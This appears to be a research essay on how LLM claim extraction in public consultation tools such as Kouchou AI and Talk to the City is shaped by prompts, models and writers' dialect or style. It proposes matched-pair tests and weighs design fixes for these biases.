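For the long comment, the staff's prompt was clearly better. The standard prompt reduced a specific proposal to a general wish for better information, while the staff's prompt kept the certificate, the website and the app. Neither claim includes the resident's point that people who don't ask for help never learn which services they could use. The staff's prompt preserved more of the detailed comment but also added more to the terse one, so an operator choosing between the two prompts would have to weigh these effects.

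### The operator's intentions

江盛 and colleagues present the bulky waste example as a warning. They write that the extractor can change the original form of a resident's opinion, and that a prompt can limit or amplify this change, so the operator's intentions can enter the results.

In their own prompt, for example, the staff told GPT-4o that it was responsible for the prefecture's digital policy and that the aim was to speed up digitalisation in a way that suited residents better. They also asked for summaries that made clear the benefits people had already felt from digital technology. This request was innocent, since the survey had asked about such benefits, but the instructions give the model some encouragement to find support for digitalisation in an ambiguous answer.

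Besides enthusiasm, Kouchou AI's overview mentioned residents who wanted measures for people whom digital services might leave behind. 江盛 and colleagues don't measure whether such opinions became less common with the staff's prompt, which an operator with a stake in the outcome would want to know.

The staff's prompts also changed the labels, in the opposite direction. The word "digital" appeared in 16 of the 20 upper-level labels with the standard prompts, but in only 6 of 20 with the staff's. Average label length fell from about 25 Japanese characters to 14. But the two sets of labels describe different clusters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling prompt. A reader of the map made with the staff's prompts would see more about shopping, health and tourism, and less about technology, although the residents' answers were the same.

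Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance, because the published examples are a selection and 江盛 and colleagues don't report running the same prompt several times. But one employee who saw the results before and after the extraction prompt was revised concluded that the output depends heavily on the prompt.

### Asking for the wrong kind of text

A prompt can also misdescribe all of the material. Kouchou AI's standard prompt did this with questions put to the chatbot AI Anno, and the extractor turned them into opinions. Someone who asks a party's chatbot about its policy on nuclear power may have no view on the subject. If the extractor writes a view anyway, the embedding places that person among supporters or opponents, and the map appears to show what people want rather than what they are curious about.

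According to *AI anna→Public hearing AI*, the tedious part of adapting a prompt to new material is changing the examples. Extraction prompts often include a few sample texts with the ideal output for each, and samples that show opinions will undermine an instruction to extract questions. Nishio adds that operators may find it too difficult to change all four of Kouchou AI's prompts at once, and proposes presets for common uses. Presets would prevent careless mismatches between instructions and examples, but they would also move the choice of extraction rule from the operator to the tool's developers.

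*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) suggests that the samples can matter more than the instructions. It compares methods for splitting sentences written by GPT-4 into smaller claims. Two methods that used the same samples with slightly different instructions produced identical claims from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash and similar claims from one about Alfred Hitchcock. Two sentences are very little evidence, but a council that published its instructions without the samples might be leaving out the more influential part.

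Rules about what to leave out also have large effects. The tool in *Traceable by Design* instructs its model to extract only what the text explicitly supports, without inferring or generalising, and to return nothing for signatures, job titles and procedural text. The model returned nothing for 33.6% of the passages it received, and the researchers suspect that these rules contributed. Returning nothing was probably right for many of those passages, and a passage is only part of a response, so this doesn't mean that a third of participants ended up with no claims. But the rule against inference would probably also exclude "applying for bulky waste collection", for which both Hiroshima prompts produced a claim.

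### Four models on the same public comments

Nobody appears to have run Kouchou AI on one consultation with several language models and compared the claims. *When Models Disagree* comes closest, but its models labelled comments instead of extracting claims. It used 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, which help people on low incomes buy food.

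Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium each decided whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and named its main argument in one or two words. Each model did this with five prompts that worded or formatted the same task differently. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a list of 17 themes that nutrition experts had drawn up for an earlier study, running each model ten times. For each comment, they compared the theme that each model chose most often.

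| Result for a comment | Models named the theme freely | Models chose from 17 themes |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agreed | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The four models were good at telling support from opposition. When they named themes freely, they matched human labels on a sample of 150 comments 92 to 97% of the time, whichever prompt they received. But they differed in how many themes they found in the comments, with GPT-5.4 averaging 237 different themes and Mistral 137. An organiser who checked only how well the models told support from opposition would have missed this difference.

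The 78.3% figure exaggerates the disagreement. The models gave one comment in that category labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Exception" and "Food Access", but all four classified it as opposing the rule. Those labels look more like different names for one concern than different interpretations, and embeddings of full claims might well have placed them close together.

Even when the four models chose themes from a fixed list, which removes differences in wording, they all agreed on only 30% of comments. This is partly because the list separates similar themes, such as "Nutrition" and "Health". The researchers argue that the list suppressed deeper disagreements without resolving them. The list's effect on accuracy partly supports this, since the models matched the human choice of theme only 41 to 70% of the time.

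All these percentages also depend on nine campaign letters, because 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of them. The researchers removed the duplicates only for a smaller follow-up. If the models disagreed about one letter, every copy added to the disagreement. In a consultation tool, an extractor's choice about a single template could likewise create or remove hundreds of similar claims.

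### Which comments divided the models

For the follow-up, the researchers selected 40 comments, ten from each row of the table, and one person labelled them without seeing the models' answers. The models and the annotator interpreted some comments differently. In one, a convenience store worker opposed the rule because the shop already stocked more healthy food than before, sold many things besides food, and would have to throw away perishable goods if it had to keep a set number on display. GPT-5.4 labelled this as a burden on small stores, Gemini as wasted inventory, and Llama and Mistral as an impact on small businesses. The annotator wrote that the rules would restrict the store's ability to operate.

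Each of these labels fairly describes part of the worker's comment. The comment was clear, but it gave several connected reasons, and each label could cover only one. All four models gave nearly the same label to a shorter comment that strongly supported more fresh food in areas with few shops. Though short, that comment was unambiguous because it stated both its position and its reason.

The comments that some models classified as support and others as opposition may be harder to classify. Gemini classified one as opposing the rule, mostly citing the burden on retailers, while the other three models classified it as supportive, mainly citing access to food. A comment that backs a rule's aim but worries about its effects could easily produce this result. It might appear on either side of a map of claims, depending on the model.

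The human annotator changed 21 of the 40 labels after seeing the models' labels, so the human labels were not a fixed standard either. Nine of the new labels matched none from the first round. When the models were given one another's labels, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine, and Llama and Mistral each changed 17.

An extractor can avoid some of this disagreement by writing separate claims, such as one about waste and another about the burden on small shops, instead of picking a main argument. The Hiroshima staff's preference for a single claim gives up part of that advantage.

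When a comment can yield several claims, the number extracted also depends on the model. *More Is Not More* (2026), which extracts opinions from simulations with language models, reports about 12 to 13 opinions per record with DeepSeek and Kimi and about 16 with GPT-5.4-mini, which split compound statements more finely. In a consultation, switching to the model that splits more would give extra dots mainly to people who write compound statements. Checking each claim's accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because one broad claim and two narrow ones can all be faithful to the same sentence.

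### Whether the prompt or the model matters more

In *When Models Disagree*, changing the model affected the themes more than changing the prompt did. The paper compared the lists of themes from different runs using Jaccard similarity, the number of themes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.13 between runs of one model with two prompts, and 0.03 between runs of two different models. Two lists of 200 themes each would share about 46 themes at 0.13 and 12 at 0.03. The measure counts only exact matches, so part of the gap reflects differences in the models' word choices.

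But the five prompts all described the same task. The two Hiroshima prompts differed on what counts as an opinion, how much context the model should have and which details to keep. Such differences could easily matter more than a change of model, and *When Models Disagree* didn't test them.

Even whether a text is classified as support or opposition can depend on the prompt. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model classified 37.1% of the texts as against abortion when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both figures were well below the 67.5% in the reference labels. The results on the food rule may have been stable partly because people tend to state their position on that subject openly.

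### One rule for everyone

An extractor with a fixed model and prompt has an advantage over a team of people because it applies the same instructions to every comment and doesn't tire. If five employees divide up 3,000 comments, each will have their own idea of where one point ends and the next begins, as the Grand Débat annotators did.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Each model did 12 versions of the task, three times each. All versions used the same definitions, but they differed in whether the models answered the two questions together, whether they saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether they stated their confidence.

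The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. If pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of one setup and 0.76 between different versions of the task with the same model. If each run labeled 30% of tweets as hate speech, chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Repeating a run would then change about 4% of the labels, and changing the task would change about 10%.

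Small differences like these add up when they point in the same direction. Across all models and versions of the task, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%. Changing the version also shifted the models' results about twice as much as it had shifted people's in an earlier study of the same tweets, although the two studies did not use identical versions. An operator who reran one setup and got the same answer would learn very little about what another reasonable setup would produce.

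The rule may also vary with how many texts are processed together. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. If an extractor processes comments in batches, the claims from one person's comment might depend on the other comments in the batch. Tweet labels are a simpler output than claims, so none of these figures applies directly to Kouchou AI.

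A change of rule affects some people more than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and three trained human coders classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the humans, and recent models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Using human coders instead would therefore not remove the need to choose a rule. Making unclear coding rules more specific increased agreement, but a more specific rule can still be wrong for a particular comment.

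If extraction works the same way, any reasonable prompt and model will produce much the same claim from "The council should repair the lights in the park", but the claim produced from "They want sorting" will depend on which prompt and model the operator chooses. Those choices would then matter most for participants whose comments need interpretation. These participants probably include many who write tersely or in a dialect, but neither Nakamura and colleagues nor *When Models Disagree* compared results by writing style. The store worker's comment shows that fluent writing can need interpretation too.

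The choice of prompt can determine whether an extractor passes a test for style. Suppose a second Hiroshima resident had written, "Please let us apply for bulky waste collection online." The staff's prompt would probably have given both residents the same claim, while the standard prompt would have given them different ones. If both residents wanted the same thing, the staff's prompt would have removed a difference in style that the standard prompt kept. But if the first resident was praising an existing service, the staff's prompt would have made the two seem to agree when they didn't.

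## How can one test whether the style confound was removed or moved?

A test needs comments whose meaning the operator already knows, such as matched pairs that state the same opinion in two styles. The operator runs both versions through a tool that embeds raw comments and through one that extracts claims first, then checks how often each tool separates them. The comment "applying for bulky waste collection" can't show whether an extractor handles style well, because only the resident who wrote it knows whether it was praise or a demand.

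Nobody appears to have published such a test of Talk to the City, Kouchou AI or any other tool that embeds extracted claims. Lequeu and colleagues compared clusters of comments with clusters of claims, but without matched pairs. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes closest, but it uses complaints about American financial companies instead of consultation comments.

### More than two versions

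A pair alone isn't enough, because an extractor can write different claims from the same comment on different days, and any rewording can change the result, even if it keeps the same style. The tester therefore needs several comparisons with each original comment. Suppose the original is "The council should not raise bus fares, as many residents depend on the service."

| Compared with | Example | What a difference reveals |
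|---|---|---|
| The same comment, run again | (identical) | The extractor's own randomness |
| Same opinion and style, reworded | "Bus fares should stay as they are, since many people here rely on the service." | Sensitivity to any change of wording |
| Same opinion, different style | "dont put the bus up, loads of us need it" | Sensitivity to style, on top of the other two |
| Opposite opinion, same style | "The council should raise bus fares, as the service cannot otherwise cover its costs." | Whether the tool still tells opinions apart |

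The last comparison catches an extractor that treats all styles alike only because it writes the same vague claim for everyone.

The test needs a reworded version in the same style because rewording alone can change the output. Jev, one of the systems that Priest tested, gives a probability for each possible response to a complaint. On a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, Jev's answers differed by 0.021 on average when it was given the same text twice. They differed by 0.091 between two paraphrases in the same style, and by 0.092 between two in different styles. A tester who compared only different styles would have attributed the difference to style, although rewording within a style changed the answers almost as much.

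A test of an extractor should also average repeated runs on the same text before comparing styles, because more runs make the result for those texts more precise but give little information about other comments. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models repeat each task 50 times on 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written in both standard and African American English. The paper averaged the answers for each text before comparing the two versions, so its main test had 15 or 20 data points, not hundreds.

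Both pipelines should use the same embedding model and the same number of clusters. The tester should also mix the pairs into a real consultation, because a map of test comments alone would have different clusters. But 200 pairs added to 3,000 real comments would make up 12% of the total, enough to pull the clusters towards them. Adding 20 pairs at a time would avoid most of this pull. If each run took 15 minutes, as in the Hiroshima trial, ten batches would take two and a half hours.

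### Where the pairs come from

People who speak both varieties can write the most trustworthy pairs, but the work is slow and the collections are small. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* lists 346 pairs from Deas and colleagues, in which speakers of the dialect wrote the counterparts. It also lists about 1,200 pairs from ReDial, a reasoning test whose questions speakers rewrote, but neither set contains consultation comments.

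Human translations can be unreliable. One well-known collection pairs 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard versions written by crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't use it for matched comparisons because it doesn't seem to measure what they intend. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) took 260 pairs from the same collection and used a language model to add versions in two varieties spoken in Nigeria. Two native speakers checked the additions, but the researchers acknowledge that they reflect what the model has learned about the varieties rather than how a community writes.

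In back-translation, a model translates a comment written in real dialect into standard English and then back into dialect. If the extractor writes the same claims from both dialect versions but different ones from the standard version, the change of dialect is a more likely cause than a bad translation. Among the tweets that passed this check in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, 82 to 95% of the disagreement over sentiment remained, so translation errors explained only a small part of it.

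The check misses mistakes that the translator and the extractor share. If both treat "The 14 be late" as a remark about one late bus, the translation will be "The 14 is late", the extractor will write the same claim from both versions, and the pair will count as a success even though the complaint that the bus is habitually late has been lost. Using different models for translation and extraction reduces this risk, and having a speaker of the dialect check the pairs reduces it further. Keeping only comments that pass also removes those on which the extractor is least stable, so the tester should report results with and without the filter.

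The cheapest method is to have a model write every version. Priest had two models each rewrite 3,000 complaints in 36 styles, which combined the writer's age, education, social class and location (city, suburb or country). Hiring translators to do this would be too expensive. The choice of model accounted for 47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint in the probability that Jev gave to paying compensation, while style effects that appeared with both models accounted for 1.6%. A test that uses pairs from only one model could therefore be badly misleading.

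Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other models compared a sample of Priest's rewrites with the originals, and one flagged an important change in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. The two models agreed on which rewrites to flag only slightly more often than chance would predict. When Priest left out every flagged rewrite, two versions of a complaint still led GPT-4o-mini to different decisions about compensation 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% when they were included. Altered facts therefore probably weren't the main cause of the different decisions, but a tester should also compare results with and without the flagged rewrites.

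Machine-written dialect also understated the effects of real dialect in two 2025 studies cited by *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. A plausible reason is that a model writes the dialect features it handles well, which an extractor will also handle easily. But machine-written dialect can overstate effects too, as it may have done in Mire and colleagues' test of reward models. A small set of pairs written by speakers of the dialect can confirm a problem found with machine-written pairs, but finding no problem with machine-written pairs is only weak evidence that real comments are unaffected.

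### A measure for each failure

The simplest measure compares claim yields:

yield gap = average of (claims from the standard version − claims from the other version)

If every test comment makes one point, every version should yield one claim. The tester should also report how often comments in each style yield no claims. If one informal comment yields none and another yields two, the average is still one, so it shows no gap between styles even though one participant's comment is no longer represented.

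To find changes in meaning, people read the claims from both versions without seeing the comments and judge whether everything in each set follows from the other. The measure is the share of pairs where this holds in both directions. "The council should not raise bus fares" follows from "The council should not raise bus fares, because pensioners can't afford it", but not the other way round. That pair fails, and the direction that fails shows that one version gained a reason or the other lost one.

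Hiding the comments matters because judges who know that two people agree may overlook a difference between their claims. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how much people's judgements can depend on what they have already seen. It compared the themes that CAT, a related tool, chose for each response with the themes that people chose. The F1 was 0.75 when analysts worked without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when reviewers started from those answers and corrected them. The two tests used different consultation questions, so the reviewers' exposure to the answers may explain only part of the gap.

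Blind judges can't detect an error that affects both versions equally. If the extractor turns both versions of an objection to the fare rise into support for it, the claims will match. A second group of judges should therefore compare each claim with its original comment, and those judging comments in a dialect should speak that dialect.

For leftover style, the tester can compare distances between embeddings, where the distance between two texts is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

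R = average distance between same-opinion pairs / average distance between opposite opinions in the same style

A ratio near 0 means that style separates people much less than disagreement does, and a ratio above 1 means that style separates them more. In the invented bus fare example with two coordinates, A and B agreed in different styles, and A and C disagreed in the same style. Before extraction, the distance was 1.28 between A and B and 0.72 between A and C, so R was 1.8. When the style coordinates shrank to 0.3, the distances became 0.4 and 1.6, and R fell to 0.25.

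The ratio R is more informative than the distance within pairs, because uniform wording brings all claims closer together. Suppose the distance between people who agree falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and the distance between people who disagree falls from 0.40 to 0.16. R is 0.75 both times, so the extractor has shrunk the distances without changing who is placed near whom.

R is an average, so a few extreme pairs can dominate it. Rivera Soto and colleagues use a test that avoids this problem, in which an embedding model must choose between a style match and a content match. An operator can treat the content match as correct and count how often A's claim is closer to B's than to C's.

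Finally, the tester counts how many pairs end up in the same cluster, which is what a reader of the map would notice. The count should include all pairs, and a pair fails if either version yielded no claims, because the map doesn't show those two people agreeing. UMAP's layout varies, so the tester should average the count over several layouts.

The result also depends on the number of clusters, since with a single cluster every pair lands together. The test therefore needs a comparison with the share of opposite-opinion pairs that land together. If 70% of the pairs that agree share a cluster and 65% of the pairs that disagree do too, the map is sorting comments by topic, and the 70% is little evidence about style.

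### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has 200 pairs of comments. Each pair makes a single point, once in standard English and once in dialect. When the tool embeds the raw comments, the two versions share a cluster in 124 pairs. When it extracts claims first, it finds none in 8 standard versions and 28 dialect versions, all from different pairs. In 140 of the remaining 164 pairs, the two versions share a cluster.

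| | Raw comments | Extracted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same cluster | 124 | 140 |
| Pairs in different clusters | 76 | 24 |
| Pairs with a version missing | 0 | 36 |
| Success among pairs where both versions appear | 62% | 85% |
| Success among all pairs | 62% | 70% |

Over all 200 pairs, extraction raised the success rate from 62% to 70%. An operator who looked only at the map would calculate 140 / 164 and report a rise to 85%. That figure makes the gain look about three times as large as it is, because it leaves out the pairs in which extraction deleted one side.

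Running the extractor repeatedly on the same standard comment shows roughly how high both figures could go. If two runs share a cluster 90% of the time, an extractor this variable can't do much better than 90% on pairs. The 85% would then seem close to the best possible, while the 70% would leave plenty of room for improvement.

Extraction also removed more of the dialect comments (14%) than of the standard ones (4%). Embedding the raw comments put 76 pairs in different clusters but removed no comments, so a reader could still have found both people's comments on the map.

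With only 200 pairs, chance could explain some of this. Suppose 22 of the 36 pairs with a missing version had shared a cluster before extraction, roughly in line with the 62% rate. If no other pair was separated, 38 pairs must have newly joined the same cluster to bring the total to 140. If extraction made no difference overall, 60 changes would split at least as unevenly as 38 gains to 22 losses about one time in 20. Of the 36 missing comments, 28 were in dialect. If both styles were equally likely to vanish, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in 800. The evidence that extraction drops more dialect comments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the clusters.

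The operator would still need the other measures to explain the 24 pairs whose claims ended up apart. If blind judges find that the claims in most of these pairs differ in meaning, the extractor is misreading comments or adding to them. If the judges find the claims equivalent, leftover style is the more likely cause, although the reworded versions might show that any change of wording has the same effect.

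### Why guessing the author's group proves little

The operator can also train a classifier to guess each participant's group from the extracted claims. This takes less effort than using matched pairs, but it can mislead. Accuracy no better than chance is supposed to mean that the style is gone, and higher accuracy that some of it remains.

Removing style should not be expected to reduce a classifier's accuracy at predicting a participant's group to chance, because groups may really disagree. Suppose a consultation hears from equal numbers of people in two neighbourhoods. In one, 80% oppose a bus fare rise, and in the other, 40% do. The extractor correctly reduces each comment to either "The council should not raise bus fares" or "The council should raise bus fares". A classifier that assigns every opponent to the first neighbourhood and every supporter to the second will be right 70% of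 the time, although the claims contain no trace of the participants' style. An extractor that brought this down to 50% would have erased the real difference in opinion between the neighbourhoods.

Studies of author traits in rewritten text have the same difficulty. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* trained classifiers to predict six traits from people's writing, then tested them on versions of the same texts that a language model had polished or rephrased. The last column compares how far each F1 score was above random guessing before and after rewriting.

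| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guess | Share of the advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |
| Morality | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 48% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 53% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 61% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |

Software can therefore still recover traits after a paraphrase, but these figures don't show how much of what remains is style. A Republican who argues for lower taxes still does so after GPT-3.5 has polished the prose, and a classifier should be able to use that. The age signal almost disappeared, which might mean that its cues were mostly stylistic, though the classifiers were already poor at guessing age from the original texts. They were also trained only on those texts, and a classifier trained on rewritten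 ones might find cues they missed. Reducing the texts to claims would probably remove more cues than polishing them, as the language models did here.

Li and colleagues found a clear case of content being mistaken for style. They compared how well several embedding models separated pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students. A general-purpose model did better than one of the two neural models built to detect style, probably because each student tends to post within the same course and so writes about the same subjects. Age creates a similar problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) notes that older people often do write more formally, so ordinary text can't show whether a model is responding to age or to formality.

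A classifier can test whether style remains in the claims. The tester gives it claims extracted from matched pairs of comments, each with a standard version and a dialect version of the same opinion, and has it guess which version the claims came from. If it is right more than half the time on pairs that blind judges found equivalent, the wording of the claims must carry traces of style. But the test leaves out comments that yielded no claims, so even chance-level accuracy would not show that both groups are represented on the map.

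Public bodies that check their tools for bias usually compare groups of real participants. The UK Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested a tool that assigns themes to responses on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers changed the tool's themes for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability and 27.6% from those who reported none. This test compares the tool's accuracy across groups, not the groups' opinions, so real disagreement between them doesn't distort the result. But disabled people write in every style, so a tool that handled rough writing badly could still have the same average accuracy for both groups. The reviewers also saw the tool's themes before judging the responses, which may have influenced their decisions.

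The Department for Transport likewise found no systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups, although it names poor English and slang as the main potential source of bias. Matched pairs would directly test whether they cause bias. Neither tool extracts claims before clustering, so the results don't apply to Kouchou AI.

### The closest test of a rewriting step

Priest tested what happens when a language model standardises people's writing before software uses it. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 18,000 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, neutral, polite style. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then rated what each complainant should receive, from 0 (no action) to 2 (money).

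Before rewriting, GPT-4o-mini gave slightly better outcomes to complaints that sounded college-educated. Rewriting cut that gap from 0.031 to 0.002, and the gap between high and low social class from 0.024 to 0.003. The systems still responded just as strongly to changes in the facts, so the gaps didn't shrink because rewriting had obscured the facts. A repeat with 100 of the complaints was too small to confirm the reduction.

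With Jev, the same rewritten texts reversed two of the gaps. Older-sounding complaints had scored 0.015 higher than younger-sounding ones, but after the rewrite they scored 0.012 lower. College-educated writing went from an advantage to a disadvantage of about the same size. All these gaps are small, but the reversal shows that whether a rewrite removes the effect of style can depend on the model that processes it. A test of a consultation tool therefore has to use the tool's own embedding model.

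Individuals also didn't fare much more consistently when the gaps between groups shrank. With GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between two versions of the same complaint fell only from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be chance, and with Jev it didn't fall at all. Some versions did better and others worse, and these differences largely cancelled out in the group averages. In a consultation, two groups could likewise be equally easy to find on the map while many pairs of people who agree remain apart.

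The rewriting removed stylistic differences in grammar and formality much better than those in vocabulary. The intended style explained 55% of the variation in grammar scores among versions of a complaint before the rewriting and 4% after. The share fell from 70% to 12% for formality, but only from 72% to 32% for vocabulary. The remaining vocabulary differences could affect an opinion map if the embedding model relies mainly on vocabulary, as MiniLM does.

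Priest's rewriting step turned each complaint into exactly one new text. In a consultation tool, the extractor also determines how many claims each comment yields, which can be none, and this caused the 36 incomplete pairs in the invented example.

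## Which changes to the design help, and what do they cost?

An extractor can drop an opinion, change it, or leave traces of style in its wording. Counting people instead of claims partly corrects for dropped opinions, and fine-tuning can make the extractor add fewer reasons of its own. Other changes alter what the tool embeds, what readers see or what participants do. The evidence for these changes is mostly indirect, because none of it comes from a consultation with matched pairs.

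### Keeping the participant's words

A tool can split a comment into spans and embed them unchanged. The resident's comment would become "dont put the bus up, loads of us need it" and "its been pitch black in the park since november, they want sorting". The model can't invent a reason or remove a hedge, because it writes nothing. Software can also check that each span appears in the comment, while checking that a rewritten claim matches the comment takes judgement.

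But spans keep all the original style, and fragments such as "they want sorting" still lack context. The closest test also counts against spans, because the judge model in the Grand Débat experiment strongly preferred groupings based on claims. Spans don't solve the problem of yield either, since Lequeu and colleagues allow passages that belong to no span, and whoever does the splitting still decides what to leave out.

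A compromise is to group the claims but attach the source quotation to each one. A reader who sees a claim about taxing large cars to fight pollution can then check whether the participant mentioned pollution. Turan and McKenzie argue that results are most transparent when they link directly to the source. In their Michigan case study, the quotations were video clips, and many viewers said the clips helped them understand the speakers better than transcripts did.

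However, a quotation doesn't move a misread claim to the right cluster. Someone has to notice the mistake first, and random checks often miss rare mistakes. Suppose 2% of claims come from comments in dialect and the extractor misreads a quarter of those, or 0.5% of all claims. An official who checks 100 claims at random has a 61% chance of seeing none of the errors. If the official checked 100 claims from dialect comments instead, about 25 would be wrong.

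Quotations also reduce privacy. Malik and Awan found that rewriting makes authors much harder to identify, and publishing the original words undoes that protection. The Michigan participants had agreed to have their names and interviews published, but people who fill in a council survey may not expect their neighbours to read their exact words.

### Reading where two maps disagree

An organiser could also make one map from the comments and another from the claims, then list each comment's ten nearest neighbours on both. If the two lists share only two comments, their Jaccard similarity is 2 / 18, or 0.11. Staff would read the comments with the lowest scores.

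A comment that yielded no claims has no neighbours on the second map, so it would go to the top of the reading list. A comment whose meaning the extractor reversed would probably also rank high, because its claim would appear near those of people who disagree with the comment.

Successful rewriting also changes a comment's neighbours. For example, it moves "dont put the bus up" away from other informal comments and towards formal objections to the fare rise. Staff would have to distinguish these changes from those caused by errors. They would also miss any confounding by writing style that affects both maps in the same way.

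The second set of embeddings takes little compute, but reading the lowest-scoring 10% of 3,000 comments would take five hours at a minute each. No published trial of this method seems to exist, so it is unclear how many errors a reader would find in that time.

### Asking participants to check their claims

The Michigan evaluation of Talk to the City tested this option on a small scale. According to *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, the AI Objectives Institute worked with Silent Cry, a non-profit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families, to interview 12 people by video in July and August 2023. Ten of them had been in prison. The tool extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of video, and participants could flag a claim for any of three reasons.

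| Reason for the flag | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or other removal request | 15 | 2.84% |
| Inaccurate | 7 | 1.32% |
| Wrong topic | 4 | 0.76% |
| Total | 26 | 4.91% |

The team corrected 11 of these claims and removed the other 15. Turan and McKenzie call the resulting 2.84% the "revised error rate", but it is the share of claims the team deleted, not the share still wrong in the final report.

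The participants judged only about one claim in 75 to be inaccurate. Six of the 12 people flagged nothing, while one had five of 37 claims removed. The extractor may have been more accurate for some people than for others, or some may have checked more carefully, but 12 people are too few to tell.

The interviews were also easier material than most consultation comments, because each person spoke for about 40 minutes on average, which gave the model plenty of context. This version of Talk to the City sorted claims with a language model instead of embeddings, so the evaluation did not test whether any style left after extraction affects where claims appear on a map.

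The AI Objectives Institute also reports that the model used words that went against the community's norms, such as "convict". A claim that convicts need better housing might summarise someone's point accurately while describing them with a word they reject. None of the three flags was specifically for wording. Organisers could ask the community which words to avoid and tell the model in the prompt not to use them.

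Participants also couldn't flag a claim that the model had failed to extract. One woman couldn't find housing after prison and moved into an abandoned house, where she felt safer than on the streets. She repaired it over several years, and the owner signed it over to her. No version of the report included her story among the quotations about access to housing. The 4.91% doesn't count this omission because it covers only the claims that the model extracted.

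A consultation could address this by showing people their claims as soon as they submit a comment and asking what is missing. Turan and McKenzie also suggest having a model ask follow-up questions, though they hadn't yet used this in their case studies. The resident who wrote "applying for bulky waste collection" could then say whether that was praise or a request. But a badly worded question could steer the answer, and the people who respond may be those who already write confidently. It would also be hard to ask people whose posts were collected from X.

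Asking whether people feel represented is easier but less informative. In *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for public discussion, describes conversations with over 2,500 Americans. Over 90% of participants felt that the summary represented their opinions, but that figure wouldn't show whether the rest included a large share of the people who write tersely or in dialect.

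### Removing style from the embeddings

Instead of changing the text, a tool can try to remove style from its embedding. Fan and colleagues use a method called LEACE, which needs a label for each text, such as its source. If X is the embedding and C the label, LEACE looks for a matrix P that makes

E|PX − X|² as small as possible, with Cov(PX, C) = 0

The first condition keeps the change to the embeddings as small as possible, and the second means the new embeddings have no linear correlation with the label. In a test with bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, the change made clusters match the texts' topics better for all ten embedding models. With MiniLM, purity rose from 0.27 to 0.41.

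Even with perfect style labels, which consultations seldom have, LEACE could remove opinions as well. In the bus fare example, A is a formal opponent of the rise at (0.6, 0.8), B an informal opponent at (0.6, −0.8), and C a formal supporter at (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose that formal and informal writers are equally numerous, that 80% of the informal ones oppose the rise, and that 80% of the formal ones support it. The groups' average embeddings are then (0.36, −0.8) and (−0.36, 0.8). LEACE has to make these averages equal, and only one combination of the two numbers does that:

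opinion + 0.45 × style

On this scale, A is at 0.96, B at 0.24 and C at −0.24. By ordinary distance, B is now closer to C, who disagrees, than to A, who agrees. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can distort content related to the label.

Matched pairs avoid this problem because both versions express the same opinion. The difference between A and B is (0, 1.6), which is entirely style. Removing that direction puts both at (0.6, 0) and C at (−0.6, 0). *Steering beyond Language* (2026) does something similar for languages, using paired texts to find what to remove. The match between clusters and languages, measured by normalised mutual information, fell from 0.569 to 0.148. Style may be harder to remove, since dialect, length and tone probably don't all lie along a few shared directions.

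*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that don't need labels. One clusters the embeddings and treats the clusters as labels. Another removes the direction in which the embeddings vary most. On Swiss court summaries in three languages, the clustering method worked as well as using true labels, and the share of searches with the right document in the top ten rose from 49% to 97%. On US Supreme Court summaries embedded with MiniLM, the clusters barely matched the sources, and the method helped little.

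These methods would be risky in a consultation, where the largest differences between embeddings probably come from the subjects of the comments. A tool might remove the difference between comments about fares and comments about park lights, and leave the differences in style. Kiepura and colleagues tested the methods only on differences in language and source, and found that removing too much can do harm. In one test, removing about 20 directions lowered topic purity to 0.215, compared with 0.242 for the untouched embeddings.

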